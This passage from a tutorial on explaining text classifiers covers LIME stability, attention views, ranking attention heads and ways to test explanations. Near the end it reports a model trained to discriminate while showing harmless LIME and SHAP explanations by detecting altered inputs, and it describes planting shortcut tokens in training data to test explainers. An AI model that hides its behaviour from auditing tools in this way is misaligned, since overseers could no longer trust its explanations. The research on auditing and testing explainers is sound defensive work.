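But XAIFooler searches for bad cases, so its results don't show how ordinary rewording affects explanations. When Burger and colleagues replaced words at random in the film reviews, 78–84% of the top words stayed at the top, about the same as in a second LIME run on unchanged text. This variation between runs also accounts for more than half of the change in top words that XAIFooler produced in the film reviews and symptom descriptions. The search could underestimate the worst case, since it takes the best replacement at each step and doesn't revise earlier choices.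 *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) examines other search methods.

The edits also made the texts less natural. Burger and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns lower probability to the words in a text. It roughly doubled for the film reviews and more than tripled for the symptom descriptions. Perhaps the classifier processed the edited texts differently and LIME's explanations correctly reflected this. The experiments can't distinguish this from a fault in LIME, and Burger and colleagues leave the cause of the instability open.

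LIME can also look more or less stable depending on how researchers compare its explanations. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) shows LIME's scores for a patient's description of heartburn before and after a few edits.

| Rank | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | heartburn (1.77) | heartburn (2.16) |
| 2 | eat (0.59) | choking (0.35) |
| 3 | vomit (0.35) | puked (0.34) |
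| 4 | choking (0.26) | eat (0.33) |
| 5 | feel (0.17) | like (0.11) |
| 6 | lot (0.15) | pain (0.09) |

The two lists share only one of their top three words, or two if "puked" is counted as the same word as "vomit", which it replaced. After the edits, the words in second, third and fourth place are within 0.02 of each other, so their order means almost nothing. A clinician would probably conclude from both lists that heartburn matters most, followed by eating, choking and vomiting.

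*Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) scores the similarity between the two word lists for the heartburn text at 0.75 out of 1, using rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list. At the setting used there, two long lists that shared only their first word would score 0.69, so 0.75 is little evidence of similarity beyond "heartburn" coming first both times. A claim that LIME is stable or unstable is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

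### Texts that nobody would write

The most basic objection to LIME is that its altered copies are unlike the texts the model was trained on. The clinic model was trained on complete letters, so its output for a letter with 100 random words missing may have little to do with how it processes real ones. If the probability falls when "chest" is removed, the model may have relied on that word, or the drop may come from the broken sentence.

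The effect can be large. In the three-word example, suppose the model gave the meaningless fragment "no" a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.10, with everything else unchanged. With the lime package's defaults, the scores for "chest" and "pain" would each fall by 0.12, or about a third. No clinician would send a note that said only "no", so the explanation would change even though the model's predictions for every realistic note stayed the same.

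*SAM* offers some indirect evidence for the objection from images, where LIME blanks out patches of the picture. Classifiers that had learned to withstand small changes to individual pixels did not consistently produce more stable LIME explanations. The paper suggests this is because they were still not robust to losing whole patches.

One alternative to deleting words is to replace them with a mask token. BERT's pretraining included filling in masked words, so its training texts contained such gaps. But they had far fewer gaps per text than LIME creates, and the clinic's own training letters probably had none. A model without a mask token needs another filler, which may have its own meaning.

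A language model could instead fill each gap with a plausible word, so that every copy reads naturally. The score would then show how much a word matters compared with its replacement, such as "chest" compared with "abdominal" in "no chest pain". Where the context makes a word easy to predict, as with "breath" in "shortness of breath", the language model would usually put the same word back, and the word would seem unimportant however much the clinic model relied on it.

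The engineer could also train the model on letters with random words missing until it handled them well. Its outputs for LIME's copies would then be more trustworthy, but the explanation would apply to the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the one the hospital uses.

Defenders of LIME can also point out that unnatural copies can still be informative. Clinicians write in fragments, and "chest pain" is an ordinary note. If the model gives it 0.90, that is evidence of how the model uses those words. The objection is strongest for copies that have lost most of their words, and a narrower kernel gives those less weight. But fewer copies then contribute to the fit, so the scores vary more from run to run unless the engineer makes more copies.

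The objection also applies to some gradient methods. Gradient times input uses only the real letter, but integrated gradients also runs the model on embeddings scaled partway to zero, which don't correspond to any text.

The engineer can run LIME on a letter twice, once deleting words and once masking them. If "breathlessness" ranks highest both times, the result probably doesn't depend on how the words were removed. If the two runs disagree, the physician can rewrite the sentence herself, for example by changing "reports breathlessness" to "denies breathlessness", and give the model a letter that a colleague might really have sent.

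## Reading attention views and choosing which heads to inspect

LIME and occlusion can suggest which words in a missed letter affected the prediction, but not which part of the model used them. The physician can look for that part in an attention view, which shows how much weight each attention head gives to each token. However, a token with a large weight may have hardly any effect on the prediction, and base BERT has 144 heads to inspect for each letter.

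### What an attention view draws

A head compares queries with keys, and softmax turns the results into attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where qᵢ is the query of token i, kⱼ is the key of token j, and d is the number of entries in each, 64 in base BERT. The head also computes a third vector for every token, the value vⱼ, and adds up the values in those proportions:

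oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

An attention view shows the weights aᵢⱼ, usually as lines of varying thickness or a coloured grid, but not the value vectors. Suppose one head has these scores for three tokens, after division by √d.

| Token | Score | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| breathlessness | 1 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.49 |
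| today | 0 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.09 |

The thickest line goes to "the", but "breathlessness" contributes about seven times as much to the head's output. Even that figure doesn't measure the effect on the prediction, because later layers may not use what the head adds, or another head may cancel it.

The labels can mislead too. By the eighth layer, the vector at the position of "pain" contains information from the rest of the letter, perhaps including the "no" two words earlier, so a line to "pain" may represent attention to the negation.

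Some attention seems to serve no purpose. Using AttentionViz, Yeh and colleagues observed that many heads in GPT-2, especially in later layers, give most of their weight to the first token of the text. Earlier research that they cite describes this token as a null position, which receives the attention when the text doesn't contain what the head responds to. AttentionViz lets users hide the first token and rescales the remaining weights. This can reveal a real pattern, but it also magnifies small weights. If the first token takes 0.95 of the weight, a token with 0.03 rises to 0.60 after rescaling.

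### Displays for one head, all heads and many texts

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, an open-source tool with three displays. The attention-head view shows the text twice, in two columns, with lines between the tokens. The model view shows a thumbnail for every head, with one row per layer, and clicking a thumbnail enlarges it. The neuron view covers a single head and shows the query and key numbers used to compute each attention weight.

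The neuron view can show how a pattern arises. In one GPT-2 head, attention weights decreased with distance from the current word. Nearly all the query vectors were alike, so the pattern hardly depended on the content of the text. A few entries in the vectors seemed to produce most of the pattern.

Vig also used the tool to look for gender bias. GPT-2 continued "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" as though "She" were the nurse, but when the prompt ended in "He", it continued as though "He" were the doctor. One head gave "She" a strong link to "nurse" and "He" a stronger link to "doctor". Vig called this a possible source of the bias. The attention pattern fits that explanation, but he didn't switch the head off to see whether the continuations changed.

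These displays show one text at a time. AttentionViz instead maps each head's queries and keys from about 200 sentences, so users can look for patterns across texts. A query and a key that are close together on the map usually have a high attention score. Yeh and colleagues found an average rank correlation between distance and score of −0.94 in BERT and −0.79 in GPT-2. Spirals on the map came from heads that link each token to its neighbour. One expert who tried the tool asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The maps are made with t-SNE, UMAP or PCA, which all introduce distortions.

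Scale remains a problem, since BERT-Large has 384 heads. LIT's original attention view shows every layer and head without ranking them. BertViz's model view makes browsing faster, but users must still choose which heads to inspect. Several experts considered AttentionViz's display of all heads at once its most valuable feature, but one who praised it for quick comparisons also worried that it might overwhelm people and asked for a way to summarise it.

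### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before choosing heads, the physician needs to know what she can learn from their attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) set two conditions for attention to explain a prediction. The weights should rank words much as other importance measures do, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested mainly recurrent networks, an older design that processes text in sequence, with a single attention layer near the output.

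To test the first condition, they compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by the effect of deleting each word, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for deletion. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.37 means the two rankings put about 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On hospital discharge summaries labelled for diabetes, τ for gradients averaged 0.38 for one class and 0.47 for the other. Gradients and deletion generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

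Attention matched gradients much better in a simpler model that processed each word separately, with τ around 0.65 on the film reviews. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network mixes information between words before it computes the weights, which would make the word labels misleading. A transformer also mixes information between tokens at each layer.

For the second condition, they shuffled the attention weights at random and left the rest of the network unchanged. In one negative film review, the typical change in output was 0.006. Moving most of the weight from "waste" to "was" also left the prediction at 0.01. But shuffling often changed the predictions for positive diabetes cases a lot, probably because the diagnosis depends on a few words in each summary.

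In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but disputed their second experiment, because its attention weights had been altered by hand, separately for each text, and not produced by a trained model. They therefore trained a second model, the adversary, to copy the first model's predictions across a whole dataset while making its attention as different as possible.

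Wiegreffe and Pinter succeeded, though the attention patterns were less extreme than the hand-altered ones. On film reviews, the adversary had an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and the average distance between their attention patterns was 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69. They also retrained the original model eight times with different random seeds. For the diabetes summaries without the diagnosis, attention already varied a lot between seeds, so the altered weights are less remarkable there.

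Wiegreffe and Pinter also replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On two news datasets, this lowered F1 by less than 0.01, so the models barely needed attention, and they dropped those datasets from the rest of the study. On the diabetes summaries, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Their last test checked whether the weights were useful to another model. They trained a simple network that processed each word separately and combined the results using fixed word weights from various sources. The table gives the network's F1 score.

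| Source of the word weights | Diabetes summaries | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original model's attention | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original attention was the best guide and the adversary's was much worse, except on a dataset about anaemia, where the two did equally well. The test is good evidence that learned attention picks out words that matter for the task, but weaker evidence that the original model relied on those words. If a clinician highlighted the important words in each summary, the highlighting would probably help the simple network too, but it would provide no information about the original model.

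Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the kind of explanation someone wants. Attention may give a plausible account, but the adversaries are a reason to be cautious about treating it as a faithful one, meaning one that reflects what the model computed. They also note that binary classifiers are especially easy to manipulate, because the model only has to reproduce one number. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) supports this with evidence that the same kind of adversary failed to produce different attention patterns on question answering and inference tasks. The clinic model has two classes, so it is one of the easier models to manipulate.

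Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned the purpose of the debate. They found that people who use attention as an explanation usually want to know which input tokens matter most, and that the intended user is usually a model developer. They argue that attribution methods suit that purpose better and that there is no compelling reason to use attention for it. LIT, which Bastings helped develop, offers both attention and attribution views. The argument seems to apply equally to the physician when she wants to know which words mattered, but it doesn't cover which head passed the information on.

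*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes attention weights as a routing signal and not as a direct indicator of what information the model uses. The paper compares attention when a language model obeyed an instruction not to produce a certain target and when it failed. In the group of cases that contained most of the failures, attention to the target's mention averaged 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both. But these figures are averages over heads. In a model with 144 heads, a change of 0.3 in one head would move the average by only 0.002, so one decisive head could easily have gone unnoticed.

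### Ranking heads by their effect on the loss

A ranking can reduce the 144 heads to a few worth opening. Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig proposed a widely used one in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019). They multiply each head's output by a mask variable ξₕ, which is 1 when the head works normally and 0 when it is off. The importance of a head is the average sensitivity of the model's loss to that variable:

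Iₕ = average over texts of |∂L / ∂ξₕ|

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) writes the score in terms of the head's output Aₕ:

Iₕ = average over texts of |Aₕᵀ ∂L / ∂Aₕ|

The two forms agree by the chain rule. Suppose a head's output for one letter is (0.5, −1) and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output is (0.2, 0.4). Their dot product is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so the letter adds 0.3 to the head's total. Reducing the head's output by 10% would raise the loss on this letter by about 0.03.

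The engineer gets scores for all 144 heads by running the model on the letters once and computing gradients. To directly measure the effect of removing each head, he would have to run the model on all 1,000 letters 144 more times. At 500 letters a second, that takes about five minutes, so he can skip the gradient approximation for a model as small as the clinic's. The approximation matters more for large models and for datasets with millions of texts.

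*Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface that shows the importance of attention heads as a heatmap, with a row for each layer and a cell for each head. Stronger colours mark more important heads. Clicking a cell opens that head's attention weights for a chosen text. An earlier tool from an overlapping team, T3-Vis (2021), helped users follow a model while they fine-tuned it. The newer interface handles models that generate text, including those with a separate encoder and decoder.

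Its score differs from Michel's. It applies the idea behind integrated gradients to the attention weights:

Attr(A) = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂L(αA) / ∂A dα

where A is now the head's grid of weights and ⊙ multiplies the two grids cell by cell. The gradient for a weight depends on the value vector that the weight multiplies. A thick line to a token with a tiny value vector therefore gets a low score, which deals with the problem in the three-token example.

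Li and colleagues tried the interface on an English-to-Chinese translation model with 6 layers of 8 heads each. Only a few heads were important, and these linked each token to its neighbours, to other tokens in the same sentence, or to tokens with a similar meaning. In a version of GPT-2 that answered multiple-choice questions, three of the five most important heads were in the first layer. These case studies were meant to demonstrate the interface, so they don't show whether other people would find the right heads faster with it.

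*HydraHead* (2026) measured how much each of the 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B mattered for retrieving information from a long text. Importance was concentrated in a small number of heads, but nearly every layer contained both critical and replaceable ones. At least for that task, returning attention from only a few layers to save memory could easily leave out important heads.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores a head by how much its output raises the logit of the correct answer. The paper argues that rankings based on attention alone generalise poorly because they don't measure whether the information a head reads from each position moves the model towards the answer. Its method treats a head's output as if it went directly to the final logits, so it can miss heads that affect the answer through later layers.

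### What the ranking misses

**Redundant heads.** If two heads pass on the same information and the model needs only one of them, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Occlusion has the same weakness with synonyms such as "dyspnoea" and "breathlessness". Yeh and colleagues cite earlier research in which removing most of a transformer's heads did not significantly reduce its performance, so redundancy may be common. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads would take the engineer almost six hours on the 1,000 letters, but about 14 minutes on the 40 missed letters.

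Michel, Levy and Neubig removed heads one after another to see how the effects built up across layers, ordering them by importance scores they had computed for individual heads. A head that looks dispensable while its duplicate is present may become essential once the duplicate is removed, so the engineer should recompute the scores while removing heads.

A head's importance score depends on the texts used to compute it. Suppose head A scores 0.5 on the 40 missed letters and 0.01 on the other 960, while head B scores 0.05 on all 1,000. A averages about 0.03 and B averages 0.05, so A ranks lower even though it is ten times as important for the letters the physician cares about. The engineer should compute one ranking on the missed letters and another on the urgent letters that the model caught. Heads that rank high only on the missed letters are good candidates to inspect first.

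The model's confidence also affects the score, because the gradient of the loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. If a head shifts the logits equally on two letters, one with p = 0.10 and one with p = 0.98, its score is 45 times as high on the first. A ranking based on the logits instead of the loss avoids this.

Michel's score uses absolute values, so a head that causes errors can rank as high as one that prevents them. A head that raises the loss on some letters and lowers it equally on others also scores high, even though removing it might leave the average loss unchanged. Keeping the sign for each letter takes no extra computation.

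**Normalising by layer can hide differences between layers.** Michel, Levy and Neubig divide each head's score by the ℓ2 norm of the scores in its layer. If two heads in one layer score 0.4 and 0.3, and two in another score 0.004 and 0.003, both pairs become 0.8 and 0.6. The layers then look identical on a heatmap, although the first layer's raw scores are a hundred times larger. The engineer should check whether a tool normalises by layer before comparing cells in different rows.

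It is also unclear how many heads to take from the top of a ranking. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) ranked heads in vision-and-language models by their role in retrieval and masked the top ones. The models could still retrieve a good deal with the top 1% masked, but masking the top 10% made them produce far more repetitive text, which suggests that the mask included heads with a more general function. The researchers settled on 5%, which would be about seven heads in the clinic model, but there's no particular reason to expect the same threshold to suit a classifier of letters.

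### What experts found useful in VisQA

In *VisQA*, Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues (2021) asked six people to use a tool of this kind. All six had built neural networks, and none had worked on the tool. The model answered questions about images, so its heads linked words with words, objects with objects, and words with objects.

VisQA colours each of the model's 136 attention maps by how concentrated the attention is. For each token, it calculates the smallest share of items whose weights add up to at least 90% of the total. In the three-token example above, the first two weights add up to 0.91, so the share is two out of three, or 67%. A low share means the head concentrates on a few items, but the head may still have little effect on the answer.

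Users can open an attention map as a heatmap or look at a head's statistics, which show how concentrated its attention usually is across the dataset and for different types of question. Four of the six experts called these statistics the least useful feature, partly because they were hard to understand. All six named the heatmap and its interactions as the most useful, especially being able to click a word and see which heads responded to it. Two said the tool overwhelmed them at first.

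The experts found it hard to judge how much a head influenced the output. They suggested drawing influential heads larger, with the influence calculated from gradients, which is closer to an importance ranking. Their low opinion of the head statistics isn't evidence against such rankings, because those statistics measured how concentrated a head's attention was.

Without seeing the model's output, the experts predicted with about 75% accuracy whether it would answer correctly. With six people and six questions, there were at most 36 predictions, and the study had no comparison group without the tool. The study also doesn't show how well the physician would do, because she has never trained a model and her letters have no objects to point to.

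One case from the study shows how attention can lead to a useful test. Asked whether a picture contained both knives and pizzas, the model answered "yes", although there was no knife. In the heads that process language, "and" received little attention, while "both" received a lot in 19 heads. Jaunet and colleagues made the attention in those heads uniform, and the answer changed to "no". Across 34 questions containing "and", accuracy rose from 62% to 76%.

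That is a gain of about five questions, and the 34 may include one of the questions that gave the researchers the idea for the change. Making 19 randomly chosen heads uniform would show whether the gain depended on these particular heads. Still, the attention maps gave the researchers an idea they could test, and the test provided stronger evidence than the maps.

### Reading attention beside perturbation scores

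The physician should start from a word that affects the prediction. Suppose the model gives one missed letter a 0.42 probability of being urgent, and this falls to 0.20 when she deletes "breathlessness". She and the engineer can then open the heads that rank highest for the missed letters and see how much weight those heads give to that word.

Readers of an attention view also need to look at the right row of the grid. If a model classifies a clinic letter from the special token at its start, the other tokens' rows in the last layer have no effect on the prediction. For a letter of 512 tokens, that is 511 of the 512 rows in each head's grid. In earlier layers any row may matter, because information can pass from one token to another before it reaches the special token.

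| Attention to the word | Effect of deleting the word | What may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| High | Large | The head may pass on information about the word |
| High | Small | The value vector is short, another word has the same effect, or later layers don't use the information |
| Low | Large | Another head passes on the information, the value vector is long, or the information has already moved to a different token |

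When the attention view and the perturbation result agree, the physician has a reasonable guess about which head to test. The guess may still be wrong, because one head can give a word a lot of weight while a different head produces the effect. When they disagree, the perturbation result is better evidence about the prediction because it comes from the output itself. But deleting a word may leave an unnatural sentence, so she should also try a natural rewording.

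The engineer can then remove the head. LIT has no built-in control for this, but he can use a hook in a library such as TransformerLens, if it supports his model. Different ways of removing a head test different things. Setting its output to zero removes everything it contributes, but may give later layers values unlike any they received in training. Replacing the output with its average over many letters is less disruptive and removes only what is specific to this letter. Making the attention uniform, as in VisQA, keeps the value vectors and removes only the differences in attention weight between tokens.

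If the probability of "urgent" falls when the engineer removes the head, this shows that the head matters for this letter, but not that it passes on information about breathlessness. To test that, he runs the letter with and without the mention of breathlessness, both before and after removing the head.

| | With "breathlessness" | Without it | Effect of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head working | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
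| Head removed | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

Here, most of the word's effect depends on the head. If the effect had stayed near 0.22, the information would have to be reaching the output by another route, even if the attention view showed a thick line for this head. The engineer should repeat the test on other letters that mention breathlessness, and with other heads from the same layer. If removing almost any of those heads shrinks the effect as much, the head that the physician picked isn't special.

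## Testing an explanation before relying on it

Suppose LIME gives "follow-up" a large negative score in a missed letter. The physician may suspect that the word pushes the model towards "routine", but the score could also come from how the model responds to LIME's altered copies of the letter, which no clinician would write. She can test her suspicion by editing real letters, and the engineer can test how reliable LIME and the other explainers are on this kind of model.

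### Editing the input

Tenney and colleagues worked this way in their film-review demonstration. The original sentence, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", and their two edits fill three cells of a four-cell table.

| | With "not" | Without "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "ultimate" | Negative (the original) | Strongly positive |
| "worst" | Mildly positive | No result given |

Removing "not" reversed the prediction, so the word matters, but a model that simply counted "not" as a bad word would have reacted the same way. Such a model should also have rated "not the worst" as more negative than the original, because the edit replaces praise with a second bad word. The real model rated it mildly positive, which suggests that the effect of "not" depends on the word it negates. Testing "It's the worst depression-era gangster movie" as well would complete the check. A strongly negative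 rating would show that "not" raises the score of this sentence, whereas it lowered the score of the one containing praise.

The edits are a weaker test of "ultimate". Replacing it with "worst" removes one strong word and adds another, so the result combines two effects. Deleting "ultimate", or replacing it with a neutral word such as "usual", would have better isolated the effect of removing it.

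The model's perfect score on the 56 reviews containing "not" is also weak evidence. The sample is small, and many of the reviews may contain other words that indicate the correct label, so a model could do well while ignoring "not". A stricter test would delete "not" from every review, have a person identify those whose meaning reverses, and check whether the model's predictions change for them.

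The physician can test "follow-up" on more than one letter. Suppose 18 of the 40 missed letters contain it. She writes down her prediction that replacing it with "appointment" will raise the probability of urgent, then edits all 18. The average probability rises by 0.12. As a control, she replaces "clinic" with "department" in the same letters, and the average rises by only 0.01. She needs the control because she chose these letters for their low probabilities, so almost any change might raise them.

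LIT can also produce edits automatically.

| Edit | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | Whether one specific change alters the prediction | It is slow, and people tend to choose edits that confirm their idea |
| Word substitution, such as "great" to "terrible" | Whether the same change has the same effect in hundreds of texts | Some results make no sense or need a new label |
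| Back-translation, into another language and back | Whether the prediction survives a rewording | Several words change at once, and the meaning may change too |
| Adversarial edits, such as those from HotFlip, which uses gradients to find words to swap | Whether a small change exists that reverses the prediction | The search looks for failures, so it can't show how common they are |

Word substitution is the best automatic method for the physician's question because it changes only the word she suspects. If HotFlip reversed a prediction by changing "Tuesday" to a rare drug name, she would learn that the model is fragile, but not whether "Tuesday" mattered in the original.

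### Deletion and insertion

Researchers often test an explainer's whole ranking of words by removing the words in order. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the two standard measures, deletion and insertion, which come from work on images. Poché and colleagues include both in Interpreto.

Deletion removes words one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the probability after each removal. If the ranking is good, the probability falls quickly, so a lower average probability indicates a better ranking. In an invented example, the clinic model gives the note "sudden severe breathlessness" a 0.90 probability of being urgent, and two explainers rank its words in opposite orders.

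| Explainer and order of removal | Start | One word removed | Two removed | All removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: breathlessness, severe, sudden | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B: sudden, severe, breathlessness | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

Explainer A's ranking is better than explainer B's. A random order is a useful baseline. If the model gives 0.25 for "severe" alone and 0.75 for "sudden breathlessness", the average over all six possible orders is 0.50, so B does worse than chance.

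Insertion starts from the empty text and adds the words in the same order, so a higher average is better. A's probabilities are 0.10, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.90, which average 0.61. B's average is 0.40.

The two measures can also conflict. If a letter contains both "dyspnoea" and "breathlessness", and either word alone is enough for a high probability, an explainer might rank one first and the other last. This ranking would score well on insertion, because the probability rises when the first word is added, but poorly on deletion, because the probability stays high until the last word is removed.

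The Python library ferret offers two related measures, which Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, define as

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

where f is the probability of the class being explained, x is the text and r is the set of top-scoring tokens. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important tokens should hurt the prediction. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the important tokens alone should nearly reproduce it. If r is just the top word, explainer A gets 0.50 and 0.30, while B gets 0.05 and 0.70.

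The result depends on how many tokens r contains. ferret therefore discards tokens with negative scores, repeats the calculation for the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and averages the results. It also uses Kendall's τ to compare the explainer's ranking with leave-one-out scores, which are the effects of removing each token on its own.

Attanasio and colleagues demonstrate the measures on the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" They describe the model's prediction as negative, but their printed output gives the positive class a probability of 0.92. These are four of the six sets of scores for the positive class.

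| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Correlation with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Gradient | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.01 | 0.53 | −0.33 |
| Integrated gradients, multiplied by the input | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

SHAP gave each "great" a score of 0.35, whereas LIME gave each a negative score. SHAP did clearly better on the measures, and Attanasio and colleagues conclude that "great" pushes this model towards a positive prediction whatever the context.

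The last row is probably not a real measurement. Integrated gradients gave all seven tokens negative scores, so ferret discarded them all and had nothing left to test. The formula can't produce a sufficiency of 1.00 when the full probability is 0.92, so both figures are likely to be default values. Yet the same explainer has the highest correlation in the table, so an engineer who chose an explainer by one column alone could end up with either the best or the worst by the other two.

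### Why a good score is not enough

Like LIME, these measures rely on the model's output for unnatural texts with missing words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) still used deletion to test explanations of newer models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, but it deleted whole sentences, which leaves the remaining sentences intact.

Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative by Hooker and colleagues called ROAR (remove and retrain). It removes the top-scoring features from the training data, trains a new model, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removals. Because the new model has seen gaps in training, gaps should no longer confuse it. But ROAR tests the new model instead of the old one. If the old model relied on "dyspnoea" and the explainer correctly identified this, the new model could learn from "breathlessness" instead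 and lose no accuracy, so the explainer would get a poor score despite being correct.

The measures can also favour explainers that work the same way as the test. If the test removes words in the same way as occlusion, occlusion always gets the best possible comprehensiveness score for a single word, and its correlation with leave-one-out scores is exactly 1. It would get these scores even if the model's behaviour on texts with words removed had nothing to do with its behaviour on real letters.

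A dishonest developer could exploit that difference. Sarpong and Commey report that Slack and colleagues showed how to train a model that discriminates on real data but produces harmless-looking LIME and KernelSHAP explanations. The model does this by behaving differently on the altered copies. The hospital has little reason to suspect its own engineer, but it should be more careful with a classifier it rents from a company. Edits that read like real letters would be harder for such a model to detect.

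An engineer can quickly check whether an explainer ignores the model by replacing the trained weights with random ones and running the explainer again. If the highlights hardly change, they can't reflect anything the model learned. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method, failed this test in research by Adebayo and colleagues. However, an explainer can pass the test and still rank the words badly.

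### Planting a shortcut

None of these tests has a known right answer, because nobody knows which words the clinic model uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created a right answer in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting tokens and training models to rely on them.

1. They took a dataset, such as film reviews, and added altered copies of some examples, making the dataset 20% larger. The copies contained made-up tokens that determined the label.
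2. They trained one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
3. They tested both on texts in which only the planted tokens gave away the label. The models trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7%, while those trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing.
4. They ran the explainers on the model that had learned the shortcut, and counted how many of the planted tokens came top.

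The simplest shortcut was a single token for each label. In a harder version, that token indicated the label only when a second token was also present. In another, the order of two tokens determined the label. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also put one of the tokens alone into some ordinary examples, so that the model couldn't treat that token as a sign of an artificial text.

The table shows results for the longer film reviews, which have about 200 tokens and are the closest match to clinic letters. Each figure is the percentage of planted tokens that the explainer ranked at the top. The LSTM is a recurrent network.

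| Explainer | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 99 | 87 | 96 | 100 | 50 | 52 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 99 | 77 | 71 | 100 | 66 | 80 |
| Integrated gradients, filler token as baseline | 99 | 62 | 61 | 100 | 71 | 79 |
| Gradient times input | 59 | 35 | 50 | 100 | 35 | 81 |
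| Average of the gradient | 41 | 38 | 41 | 25 | 27 | 20 |

For BERT, the length of the gradient did best, although some earlier researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. It can show that "follow-up" matters, but not which class the word supports. The average of the gradient's entries did badly, probably because positive and negative entries cancel out. On the LSTM, the length of the gradient typically found only one of the two tokens in the harder shortcuts. An engineer therefore can't assume that a method recommended for one type of model will work on another.

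The settings also affected the results. For ordered pairs in these reviews, LIME found 44% of BERT's planted tokens with 100 copies, Interpreto's default, but 70% with 1,000 and 71% with 3,000. Integrated gradients found 99% of the single tokens with a mask token as the baseline, but 59% with a list of zeros. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

The results come from one training run per model, so small differences between explainers may be due to chance. The planted tokens also determined the label completely and had no other meaning. A real shortcut, such as one clinic's letterhead, would probably be a weaker clue among many others.

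In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested a more realistic version on GPT-2. They put one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, altering only 0.3% of the training set. The model still learned the shortcut, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 54% when the researchers inserted the "negative" actor's name into positive reviews.

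Eshuijs and colleagues then checked whether explainers gave the shortcut name a higher score than a random name in the same review. LIME separated the names better than integrated gradients did, which fits most of the BERT results. Their new method, which traces the output of selected attention heads back to the tokens, matched LIME on one measure of separation and beat it on another. They designed it after studying how the model processed these same names, so it may do less well on other shortcuts. They didn't test the length of the gradient, which had done well with BERT, so their study can't confirm that result.

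The engineer could run a similar test by adding an invented reference code to copies of some training letters and training a second clinic model. If the physician suspects a phrase, the planted text should also be a phrase, because an explainer that finds single tokens may still miss a phrase.

### When explainers disagree

Bastings and colleagues show a film review in LIT for which four attribution methods disagree about the token "eastwood". Gradient norm scores it highest of all the tokens, integrated gradients scores it in the middle, and LIME and gradient times input score it lowest. A developer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names could find evidence for and against that suspicion on the same screen.

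Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two of the data scientists almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree. Most cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw scores.

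The researchers then compared six explainers on an LSTM that sorted news texts by topic. They looked at the top 11 words for each text, a quarter of the average length of 44 words. For most pairs of explainers, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists. Two random rankings of 44 words would agree on about 2%, so by this measure the explainers agreed little more than they would by chance.

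This measure is strict, though. If one explainer lists "breathlessness, chest, pain" and another lists "clinic, breathlessness, chest", they share two of three words, but neither word has the same rank in both lists. When Krishna and colleagues ignored the order, the gradient and gradient-times-input methods shared 61% of their top words, compared with 25% expected by chance.

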